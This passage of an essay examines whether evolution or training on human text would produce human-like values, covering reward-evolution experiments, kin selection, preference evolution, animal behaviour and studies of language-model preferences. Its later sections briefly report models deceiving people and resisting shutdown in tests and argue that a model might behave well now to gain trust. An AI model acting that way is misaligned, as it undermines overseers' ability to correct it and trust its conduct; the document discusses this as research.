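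Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, but gave no statistical tests and few technical details. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times, with each run lasting up to 2,000 steps.

| Agents with neural networks | Average survival of the population |
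|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 steps |
| Learning only | 1,015 steps |
| Fixed random weights | 905 steps |
| Evolution only | 837 steps |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than agents that only evolved. Adding evolution to learning increased survival by only 6%, perhaps because many populations died out before selection had much time to act. The agents' design mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, agents that only learned lasted 1,149 steps, and those that also evolved lasted 1,277. These figures support Ackley and Littman's main result but do not show whether separate populations evolved the same goals.

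### Why the best reward is not fitness

As Singh, Lewis and Barto point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, reinforcement learning theory leaves the source and nature of rewards unspecified, so it cannot settle whether selection should favour a reward for fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They defined an agent's fitness as how often it ate, gave agents different reward functions, and measured which agents had eaten most by the end of a lifetime of learning.

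In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, the agent lived in a small grid with two boxes in fixed corners. Closed boxes contained food, but the agent had to eat it immediately after opening the box, before it escaped. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best ones rewarded eating, but also gave a hungry agent more reward, or a smaller penalty, when it had just opened a box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of life. Agents with the best reward function opened them anyway, and knew what to do when food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

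The second experiment had three corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. After the agent ate it, a new worm appeared in another corridor, where the agent could not see it from a distance. The reward had two parts:

reward = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so the second part rewards novelty. The researchers searched for the values of a and b that led to the most eating.

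| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Agents rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because they kept expecting food where they had found it before. With the best reward, an action last taken ten steps earlier earned 0.89 for novelty, about six times the reward for having eaten. An observer might reasonably conclude that this agent valued exploration more than food, although the researchers had chosen its reward only for how much it led the agent to eat.

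Singh and colleagues conclude that such rewards make up for an agent's limitations. They cite an argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. Real animals do better with rewards for eating, sex and exploration. A child can learn from the taste of juice within seconds, but she would have to wait decades to learn how drinking it affected the number of grandchildren she had.

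If the best reward depends on a learner's limits, two species with the same needs could evolve different values because they learn differently. A species' way of life matters too, since the best rewards for the boxes depended on whether food was available from the start. But the researchers searched for good reward functions directly instead of evolving them, so selection might not find the same ones. They also defined fitness in advance as eating. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) avoids that choice by making survival the only test of success.

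### What culture adds

Children also get values from other people. A girl whose parents praise her for sharing her juice, and frown when she drinks it all, may come to care about sharing. If Byrnes is right about the drive to be liked, approval is itself an innate reward, strongest when it comes from people who matter to the child. Her genes make her sensitive to praise, but her society determines what she is praised for, which may be finishing her food in one family and fasting on holy days in another.

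Selection on genes affects cultural values only indirectly, by shaping whom children copy and whose approval they want. A cultural value can spread even if people who hold it have fewer children. Monks who value celibacy may have no children, but they can teach that value to hundreds of novices. The value can last for centuries if each generation of monks recruits the next.

Culture also changes the surroundings in which innate rewards operate. A strong liking for sweetness was probably useful when honey and fruit were hard to get, but the same reward now draws people to cola and ice cream. Some people take drugs that reduce their appetite because they care more about their health or appearance. A learned value can therefore lead people to weaken a drive that evolved by natural selection.

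Twin studies can make culture look less important than it is. A twin study within one country cannot measure the effect of growing up in that country, because everyone in the study did. Comparisons between societies sometimes find large differences even in basic perception. In the 1960s, researchers tested people in 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari did not experience the illusion. One explanation is that the students had grown up among buildings with square corners. Upbringing probably affects values at least as much as it affects perception.

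### How tightly genes hold adult values

Selection can make innate rewards very similar across a species without making adult values equally similar. Byrnes guesses that describing the human innate reward system would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything one adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. Miller thinks more of human values are innate, but even by his figures, much of the variation between people does not come from genes.

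People with the same innate rewards will develop similar adult values if they also have similar bodies and upbringings. Nearly all humans have a tongue that detects sugar, feel pain when injured, and depend on adults for years, so the same innate rewards attach to similar things, such as food, safety and the people who look after them. A cat raised in the same kitchen as a child will not learn to love juice for its sweetness, because cats have no working receptor for sugar. If the same child had grown up in a society without sweet drinks, she would still enjoy sugar, but she might value honey, or the respect that comes from being able to go without it.

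All living humans share recent ancestors and have almost the same innate rewards. Another run of evolution could produce creatures with different senses, limits on learning and kinds of childhood, and each of these differences could change what the adults value.

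## Which values selection on reproduction favours

Another species' senses and childhoods might be very different from ours, but all of its ancestors must have reproduced, which alone supports some predictions about what the species would value. Natural selection often favours selfishness, and Boudry (2025) holds in *The Selfish Machine* that it is so competitive that it tends to make creatures selfish and aggressive. But selection can also favour helping, and biologists have worked out fairly precise conditions for when it does.

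### Basic wants

Offspring are a poor guide for an animal's learning because they come late and there are so few of them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. An animal that tries each once and then sticks with whichever gave more, choosing at random after a tie, ends up with B a third of the time. Its final choice yields 1.56 offspring on average. An animal born preferring A averages 1.67, because its preference reflects the results of many ancestors. For the same reason, selection should favour built-in tastes for food, safety and sex in any evolved animal that learns, although an asexual species would have no reason to want sex.

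Selection is also likely to favour some impatience, which Robson and Robalino derive from mortality and population growth. If adults have a 2% chance of dying each year and the population grows by 1% a year, an offspring planned for next year adds about 3% less to its parent's share of the population than one born now, and one planned for 30 years' time adds about 60% less. A long-lived species with a stable population should be more patient.

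Evolved minds may also find it hard to stay satisfied. Rayo and Becker (2004), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, model happiness as a signal that guides choices and can only vary between 0 and 1. An animal picks the action that it expects to make it happiest, but makes small errors when comparing actions. If happiness rose gradually over every possible outcome, similar actions would feel almost the same and the animal would often pick the worse one. In the model, these errors do the least harm if

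happiness = 1 when y ≥ ŷ, and 0 when y < ŷ

where y is the outcome, such as the amount of fruit found, and ŷ is the average outcome of the best available action. A forager who can expect 10 pieces of fruit is happy with 12. If she moves to a richer forest where she can expect 20, the same 12 pieces disappoint her. Her neighbours' harvests also tell her how much fruit there is to find, so their success raises ŷ and makes her less happy with her own, which is a form of envy.

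Real feelings come in degrees, so the model is an exaggeration. But its main assumptions, that feelings are limited and comparisons are imperfect, could easily hold on other planets. The model predicts little about what a species would want, because y could stand for fruit, rank or the welfare of friends.

### When helping pays

Selection can favour a gene for helping if the help goes to others who carry the same gene. William Hamilton published the condition in 1964:

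rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is relatedness, roughly the probability that the two share a gene because they inherited it from a recent common ancestor. Suppose an animal that shares a meal has 0.1 fewer offspring as a result, and the recipient has 0.3 more.

| Recipient | r | rb | Does sharing pay? |
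|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 0.15 | yes |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 0.075 | no |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.0375 | no |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | no |

Hamilton's rule follows from the Price equation, in which selection increases a trait if fitness rises with it. Let g be 1 for animals with the helping gene and 0 for the others, and let g′ be the same for an animal's partner. An animal's fitness is k − cg + bg′, where k is a constant, c is the fitness lost by helping and b is the fitness gained from being helped. Compared with animals without the gene, those with it lose c but gain rb on average, because their partners are more likely, by an amount r, to have it too. Selection therefore favours the gene when rb > c. Kinship is the most common reason why helpers meet other helpers, but the rule holds for any other reason too.

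Unrelated animals can also gain by helping each other if they meet repeatedly, which is called direct reciprocity. Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the other's by 3, and after each meeting there is a probability w of another. Two animals that begin by helping and then copy the other's last move (tit-for-tat) each gain 2 per meeting, or 2/(1 − w) in total on average. An animal that never helps gains 3 from such a partner once and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore does better if w is more than 1/3, and in general if w > c/b, where c is the fitness the helper loses and b is the fitness the other gains.

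The condition keeps helpers from losing to cheats once helping is common, but doesn't explain how helping became common. Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes, since one accidental refusal starts a long series of retaliations. A more forgiving version, which helps after a refusal with probability 1 − c/b (2/3 in this example), does better, so selection can favour some forgiveness.

In indirect reciprocity, an animal helps those who have a reputation for helping others. Selection can favour this if the probability of knowing someone's reputation is greater than c/b, where c is the fitness the helper loses and b is the fitness the recipient gains. Indirect reciprocity allows help between strangers who will never meet again, but it requires a good memory and reliable gossip. Humans are the only species known to rely on it heavily.

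These conditions concern behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. One animal might return a favour out of gratitude, and another because it has calculated that it will need more favours.

### When preferences themselves evolve

Economists have built models in which individuals inherit preferences, choose whatever best satisfies them, and have offspring according to the material results. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) assume a large population in which pairs meet at random to play the same game, with both players in the same position. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences. The random matching may be biased, so that individuals meet their own type more often than its share of the population would predict, for example because relatives live near one another. The index of assortativity, σ, measures this bias for rare types, from 0 if they meet others purely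 at random to 1 if they meet only their own type.

Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from doing x when the other does y. The preferences that selection favours are

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

The first term is self-interest. The second is what the individual would get if both did x, which is close to Kant's test of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The weight κ is the degree of morality, and Alger and Weibull show that selection favours κ = σ.

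A rare mutant that does x in a population where everyone else does y meets its own type with probability σ and the others with probability 1 − σ. Its average payoff is therefore (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x), which is the formula above with κ = σ. If y is itself the x that maximizes this payoff, no mutant can do better.

Their numerical example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 3 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 7. People with κ below 1/4 always defect, and those above 2/3 always cooperate. Those in between cooperate with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ). Siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents have a σ of 1/2, so selection would favour cooperating two thirds of the time. If people met at random, selection would favour complete selfishness.

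Species with different family structures or patterns of movement should therefore evolve different degrees of morality. *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013) similarly reports that migration between generations determines whether selfishness or concern for others evolves. Offspring that settle near their parents mostly meet neighbours with similar inherited preferences, which raises σ.

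The theorem constrains preferences only through the choices they produce. If a mutant has different preferences but makes the same choices, it gets the same payoff, so selection can't remove it. A creature that cares about doing the right thing and one that only acts as if it did are equally successful until a new situation leads them to act differently.

Selection works differently when individuals can see each other's preferences. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) gives the example of two people fishing in the same lake. A person who fishes with effort x while the other fishes with effort y gets a payoff of (10 − y/2)x − x². If both care only about their own payoffs, each chooses an effort of 4 and gets 16. If one of them is spiteful and counts half of the other's payoff as a loss to himself, he raises his effort to 4.52, and the other, who knows he is spiteful, cuts hers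 to 3.87. He then gets 16.02 and she gets 14.98, so spite can spread. If everyone were this spiteful, each would get only 14.81.

In the general version, the payoff is (m + ky)x − x². A negative k means that one person's effort makes the other's less productive, as in fishing, and a positive k means that it makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork. The only stable weight on the other's payoff is k/(2 − k). For m = 10, this gives:

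| | Competition (k = −0.5) | Teamwork (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight on the other's payoff | −0.2 | +0.33 |
| Payoff to each if both are self-interested | 16 | 44.4 |
| Payoff to each at the stable weight | 15.6 | 46.9 |

The same kind of selection can therefore produce mild spite in a species that competes for food and altruism in one that hunts in teams. Most social animals both compete and cooperate, and the model doesn't cover cases where one set of preferences has to serve in every situation.

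In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2019) review such models and conclude that selection favours pure material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. Few animals live in populations like that. This is evidence against evolved minds being entirely selfish, but the alternatives include spite and favouritism as well as kindness. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), where individuals choose whom to interact with, neither pure selfishness nor a pure desire for the highest joint payoff prevails in every game. The paper also describes "parochial efficient" agents, who achieve the highest joint payoff when matched with their own type.

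### Bees, lions, octopuses and meerkats

Honeybees are eusocial, meaning that most members of a colony help to raise the young of a few breeders. Workers will die stinging an intruder, which Hamilton's rule can explain because the colony is a family. The rule also explains why workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. A queen mates with a dozen or so males, so a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons (1/4) than to other workers' sons (about 0.15 on average). Naked mole-rats, which are eusocial mammals, are also devoted to their own colony and attack members of others.

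Lions have motives for looking after the young, but a male protects only his own cubs, not those fathered by another male. Males that take over a pride usually kill the small cubs they find there. The mothers then become fertile again much sooner, which matters because the males may have only two or three years before rivals drive them out. Lionesses often nurse one another's cubs, which are usually related to them.

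Most octopuses live alone. A female typically guards her eggs for weeks or months without eating and dies around the time they hatch, so she never raises her young. Many octopuses eat smaller octopuses. Yet they can solve puzzles and learn quickly, which makes them the best evidence that considerable intelligence can evolve without anything like friendship.

Among cooperative breeders such as meerkats, adults help raise young that are not their own. Meerkat helpers guard and feed the pups, which are usually their younger relatives, but some helpers are unrelated to the pups. The dominant female often kills other females' pups. Humans resemble cooperative breeders more than other great apes do, since fathers, grandmothers and older siblings often provide much of a child's food.

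All these animals want food and avoid injury. Most make large sacrifices for some young, though not always their own. Many fish and insects abandon their eggs. The social animals distinguish members of their group from outsiders, and many compete for rank or the right to breed. None shows much concern for strangers. This pattern fits the theory reasonably well, but biologists already knew about most of this behaviour when they developed the theory, so it is a weaker test than a new prediction would be.

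### Would evolution produce the same motives again?

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution restarted from the animals of the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, chance would determine which groups survived, and anything like humans would be unlikely to appear. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied some of the fossils Gould wrote about, argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable, citing hundreds of cases in which separate lineages had evolved similar features.

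In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that natural selection must operate wherever complex life exists, so aliens would face the familiar problems of getting energy, avoiding predators and living with others. Many would arrive at familiar solutions, including cooperation. The argument is more persuasive for broad motives than for specific ones. For example, kin selection should work on any planet with inheritance, but whom it led aliens to favour would depend on how they reproduced.

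Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, point out that convergence always depends on certain conditions. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both are vertebrates that swim fast, and fast-swimming invertebrates look different. Convergence also requires separate origins. Many animals have hooves, but they inherited them from a common ancestor, so hooves might have evolved only once.

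Lions, meerkats and humans all nurse and protect their young, but they inherited the basis of this care from early mammals, so they are closer to one observation than to three. The philosopher Russell Powell makes a related point in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). Even when two related lineages evolved a feature separately, both may have used the same inherited genes and developmental processes. Convergence between distant lineages is much better evidence that the feature would evolve again. Powell thinks brains that build up a picture of the world would probably evolve again, because insects, octopuses and vertebrates developed theirs largely independently. He is much more doubtful about technological culture like ours, which has appeared only once.

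Conway Morris and Powell deal mainly with bodies and abilities, but the same test can be applied to motives. Care for the young passes because it evolved separately in octopuses, spiders, earwigs, birds and mammals. Helping to raise others' young also passes, because it evolved separately in ants, termites, shrimp, birds and mole-rats. Infanticide by males passes too, since it occurs in some spiders and birds and in many mammals. Concern for strangers fails, or at least has too few clear cases to count.

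Social motives, such as loyalty and concern for reputation, might be common among species clever enough to build a civilisation. Kulveit and Hadshar note that higher intelligence evolved several times, including in primates, crows, whales and elephants, all of which are social. They mention the hypothesis that animals became intelligent by competing to understand one another. If intelligence usually evolves this way, most civilisations would come from social species with such motives. Octopuses are an exception because they are intelligent but mostly solitary, though they have not built a civilisation.

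### Empathy as a by-product

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a guess about why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe:

1. Our ancestors lived in competitive groups and needed to predict who would help them and who would betray them.
2. Brains are too complicated to predict easily, but each ancestor had a very similar brain to use as a model.
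3. They evolved the ability to imagine having another person's knowledge and wishes, and to see what they would then think.
4. The imagined thoughts were not fully separate from their own feelings, so imagining someone else's pain hurt a little.

If this is right, selection favoured the ability to predict other people, and empathy was an accidental side effect. An AI could not use its own brain as a model of a human's, because it does not start with a humanlike one, so it has to learn about human pain from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares say the real story is probably more complicated and may have begun long before primates.

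The last step is the most doubtful. *Against empathy-by-default* objects that brains easily attach very different feelings to somewhat similar situations. Someone can love feta and dislike tofu, and a brain could likewise learn that another person's sore toe is not its own. Our feelings towards enemies are also a problem for the by-product account. People have at least as much reason to predict their enemies as their friends, but often feel little sympathy for enemies and may enjoy their pain. This suggests that selection shaped empathy because empathy was itself useful, as in Byrnes's account, where innate circuits respond differently to friends and enemies.

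Other animals could help decide between the two accounts. If empathy comes from modelling other minds, it should be strongest in the species that do this best. Chimpanzees keep track of what their rivals have seen and comfort members of their own group, but they also kill members of neighbouring groups. Prairie voles, which live in lasting pairs, groom a distressed partner more than usual, while the closely related but less social meadow voles do not. Prairie voles are not thought to be especially good at modelling other minds, so their behaviour fits better with innate circuits that selection favours in species with close bonds. Finding that an animal that evolved to outwit others of its kind, with no history of close bonds, shares their distress would be better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares.

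### Three conditions for wide concern

Soares also suggests that three conditions had to combine for human concern to extend so far beyond the family, and he is unsure how often they occur together elsewhere.

The first is that an individual's success depended on more than close relatives. The supplement contrasts this with aliens whose families are like those of ants. An alien that worked almost only with close relatives would have little use for a general sense of friendship.

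The second is that our ancestors were not clever enough to calculate how much each relationship was worth. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens that became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might care about each relative in exact proportion to the share of genes they have in common, whether 50% or 12.5%, and form all their other alliances by explicit agreement.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, give this condition some support. They studied the same kind of game as in the fishing example, but also let individuals commit to a fixed action regardless of what the other player was like. When thinking reduced fitness and there was only one game, selection favoured a simple fixed action, and concern for others disappeared. When individuals played many different games and lost enough fitness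 for each separate rule they had to learn, simulated populations settled on a general concern for others' payoffs. That concern could be positive or negative depending on the games, so limited calculation can produce general spite as easily as general kindness. The model assumes that individuals know one another's preferences.

Soares's third condition is that selection did not have time to narrow our concern again. If people with a gene variant for narrower concern had 1% more children, the variant would take about 920 generations, or 23,000 years, to spread from 1% of the population to 99%. In the 10,000 years or so since farming began, it would have reached only about 35%. So if wide concern began to leave people with fewer children when they started living among large numbers of strangers, selection would not yet have removed it.

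But wide concern may not reduce reproductive success at all. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares acknowledges the main evidence for this, which is that sociopaths have not taken over the population. People are fairly good at noticing who doesn't really care about them, and avoid making deals with such people. If the benefits of being trusted make up for the disadvantages of kindness, then kindness would survive even if selection had more time to act, and it should be more common among aliens. One test would be to measure whether unusually kind people in small societies have fewer surviving children than others.

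Soares replies that kindness is only one way to become a trusted partner. A species could instead rely on a long record of honesty, have minds that others can easily read, or merge completely with its allies. Even a species that adopted some of its partners' goals might differ from us in how many it adopted, how long its patience lasted and what it counted as cheating. A commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* objected that kind values occur "often and reliably in nature". Both could be right, because kindness within a group is common, but the human version may still be unusual in its details.

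Culture may have widened human concern further. Yudkowsky and Soares say the Christian belief that God made all people played an important role in ending most slavery, and they doubt that humanity would have reached the same view whatever its history. However, Mozi in China and the early Buddhists in India taught concern for everyone centuries before Christianity. Several cultures therefore arrived at the idea separately, although their people all had human brains. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us.

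### Which motives to expect

Theory and the animal evidence together suggest a rough ranking of values for a species that evolved without a designer and whose members learn during their lifetimes.

| How common among evolved minds | Motives | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | getting food or other energy, avoiding injury, doing whatever leads to reproduction, some impatience | every ancestor survived long enough to reproduce, and could have died at any time |
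| Probably many | caring for some young, comparing results with expectations | care evolved in many distant lineages, while habituation rests on a model and on human evidence |
| Most social ones | favouring kin or familiar partners, wanting a good standing in the group, resenting cheats, distrusting rival groups | Hamilton's rule, reciprocity, and similar behaviour in insects, birds and mammals |
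| Perhaps only ours, or a few | sympathy for strangers and other species, fairness to those who can never repay it | clear only in humans, and uneven even there |

The first three rows would make evolved minds less varied than they could be, and somewhat like us. But two species can share a motive and direct it at different things. Human parents usually love their child rather than the child's genes, and *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* suggests that they would still love children who gave up their genomes. An alien might instead be devoted to a colony, or to whatever hatches from a particular clutch of eggs.

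Sharing a motive can make conflict worse. When a male lion kills a rival's cubs, he wants cubs of his own and the mother wants to protect hers, so both have motives that favour their own young. Similarly, aliens who loved their children as much as we love ours might be willing to take our planet for them.

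## What training on human text does to a model's values

If aliens with no human contact resembled us, it would be because similar pressures had shaped them. Language models, by contrast, learn from trillions of words that people wrote. Few researchers doubt that this teaches models a great deal about human values, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes models likely to share those values.

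### From predicting words to representing people

Suppose the training text includes a story in which Ana knits her brother a scarf. He hates it, tells her he loves it, and hides it in a drawer. When she asks why he never wears it, he says he is saving it for the winter. A network would learn to predict his excuse in roughly these steps:

1. At first, every word gets about the same probability.
2. The network learns which words are common and which tend to follow one another. This is enough to expect a noun after "the", but not to prefer "winter" to "burglars".
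3. Many of the remaining errors come where the next word depends on what someone believes or wants. Here the brother dislikes the scarf, Ana believes he likes it, and he wants her to go on believing it.
4. Keeping track of beliefs and wants helps with countless other stories too, so gradient descent strengthens the weights that do it.
5. Later in the story, Ana finds the scarf and calls her brother either sweet or a liar. Predicting which takes some grasp of how people judge such lies.

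The error for each word is −log₂(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. If keeping track of the brother's motives raises p for "winter" from 1/8 to 1/2, the error falls from 3 bits to 1.

Researchers have not watched this whole sequence happen, because they can so far read only parts of a large network. They understand some small networks much better. *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a LessWrong dialogue between a fictional AI optimist and pessimist, describes a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 10 plus 4 makes 2. The network placed the numbers on a circle and used trigonometry, which also worked on sums it had not seen. The optimist adds that two separately written programs for representing English words, trained on different text, found very similar relations between the words. This suggests that separately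 trained networks often learn the same concepts, but not that they learn the same values.

### One network, many characters

The authors of the training text include nurses, lawyers, con artists and teenagers in a bad mood. To predict what comes next, a model has to work out what kind of person is writing. The ideal way to do this is Bayes' rule:

P(writer | text) ∝ P(text | writer) × P(writer)

Suppose 90% of phone reviews come from honest customers and 10% from paid promoters, and that promoters are nine times as likely as honest customers to write a gushing sentence. After one gushing sentence, the two kinds of writer are equally likely. After a second, the odds are nine to one that a promoter is writing, so a good predictor will continue with more gushing. Networks have to approximate this calculation to predict well, though they don't carry it out explicitly.

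A pretrained network can produce almost any character, including cruel ones. Developers can get it to act as an assistant by giving it a document that describes a helpful AI and then gives a user's question, because the most likely continuation is a helpful answer. Post-training makes this character the default. The variety of characters within one network doesn't show that separately trained networks differ, since two training runs might both learn the same characters.

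It is unclear whether such a character's values count as the model's. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, another dialogue between the same optimist and pessimist, the pessimist calls the assistant "just roleplay", since a different prompt could make the model claim to be a cat. The optimist answers that "a simulation of an agent is an agent". I think the optimist has a point in practice, because if someone lets an assistant manage their email, the character's aims will affect what happens to the email. But the cat example shows that a different prompt can be enough to replace one character with another.

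Post-training may also leave a model with more than one character. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings of the options explain a single model's repeated choices better than one ranking does.

### Concepts that exist before motives

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the order in which a model learns things makes human-like motives more likely. A model has to understand words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" to predict text, so it already has these concepts when post-training shapes its motives, and those motives can include them.

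Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not make them want it. It could only give them desires for things that tended to go with fitness, such as food and sex. People today can satisfy their desire for sex while using contraception because that desire was never a desire for fitness.

The argument is also relevant to Turner's problem of how genes could attach a value to a concept that forms years after birth. Gradient descent can act on a concept after the network has learned it. If some of the network's weights already distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones, and developers reward honesty, the gradient will point toward relying more on those weights.

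Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. His claim is about likelihood, and he offers three pieces of evidence:

- Researchers who look inside networks often find concepts that people recognise, although they may be more likely to notice and report those.
- Fairly simple post-training has produced assistants that behave well in many situations unlike their training examples.
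- When models deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they mostly did so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or being helpful.

He also complains that pessimists treat Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the rarity of such cases since then as evidence that it is easier.

Still, Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that models' motives will be strange. He was unsettled by transcripts of models' private reasoning from research on scheming. He compares such models to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but are reliable enough to use. On this view, a model's values could be far from ours in some respects without causing trouble in the situations that come up.

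His argument has a gap, because human text also teaches models about flattery, exam technique and what pleases a grader, and gradient descent could build motives from those concepts instead.

### Predicting a drunk without drinking

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that prediction requires only knowledge. A model doesn't have to become friendly to predict friendly people, just as nobody has to get drunk to predict what drunk people say. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they compare a language model to a mind shut in a box with trillions of examples of conversation between two creatures nothing like itself. With enough time, it could predict them very well without wanting anything they want.

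*If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* answers the point about concepts more directly. It agrees that human data makes human concepts more salient to a model, but argues that a tangle of machinery drives the model's behaviour and will not aim at "kindness" in the way we mean the word. One of its examples is that chatbots seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic.

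The optimist in the LessWrong dialogue asks why the same reasoning doesn't show that a network can predict sums without doing arithmetic. The pessimist replies that arithmetic consists only of knowledge, whereas being drunk or nice involves something more, which would interfere with prediction. Being drunk clearly would, because it impairs thinking, but it is less clear why being nice would make anyone worse at predicting nice people.

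The optimist also objects to comparing the model to an actress who has her own motives behind the role. She says a language model is itself a model of people, not an agent that has one. Pretraining doesn't obviously give the network any motives apart from those of the characters it produces. The pessimist thinks this will change as systems become more capable, because powerful thinking involves searching for ways to reach a goal, and training will favour systems that do this well.

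I don't think either side's main argument settles the matter. The drunk analogy shows that friendliness is unnecessary for predicting friendly people, but not that a network will end up unfriendly after developers reward friendliness. Carlsmith shows that the right concepts are at hand, but not that they will win. The two views do lead to different expectations:

| | If human concepts come to guide motives | If they serve only prediction |
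|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in unfamiliar situations | mostly good, with failures people can understand | fails in ways that are hard to foresee |
| Reasons for bad behaviour | usually recognisable | often strange |
| Effect of much greater ability | gradual change | possibly a sharp change, once misbehaviour would succeed |

The last row shows why the dispute is hard to resolve with current models. The pessimist says a model may behave well now to gain trust, as a con man may repay a $5 loan so that his victim will trust him with more. Good behaviour by today's models is therefore evidence for Carlsmith's view only to the extent that the other view predicts worse behaviour from models at this level of ability.

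### Coherent and increasingly similar choices

Researchers have tried to measure models' values by asking them to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, in both orders, and asked which the model preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ², so that

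P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. More capable models also had more similar rankings. Mazeika and colleagues call this "utility convergence" and suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes it, though they did not test this.

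Some of the convergence could reflect better measurement. Suppose the true similarity between two models' rankings is 0.9. If half of the variation in each measured ranking is noise, the measured similarity will be 0.45. If 5% is noise, it will be about 0.86. Small models choose less consistently, so they would look less alike even if their underlying preferences were just as similar.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that such results depend on which answers the model can choose from. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when it had to pick a side, but when they added "no preference" to the scale, it chose that for every pair. A forced choice can therefore produce a consistent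 ranking even if the model treats the lives as equal whenever it can.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models act on such rankings. They first repeated the measurement with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in that model's ranking. A panel of other models judged the work without seeing the promise.

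| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
| Plea to try hard, against no plea | 77% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 41% |

The first result is no different from chance. The models could do better work, since pleading with them helped, but promising an outcome they ranked highly did not improve it. If a value is something a mind pursues, most of these rankings don't look much like values. The exception is harm, where Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and the models did worse work when winning would support those causes.

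### Similar sentences

A second line of research compares what models write when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and looked closely at 25 of them. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. The average similarity between different models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their advertisements for an iPhone case shared several phrases word for word.

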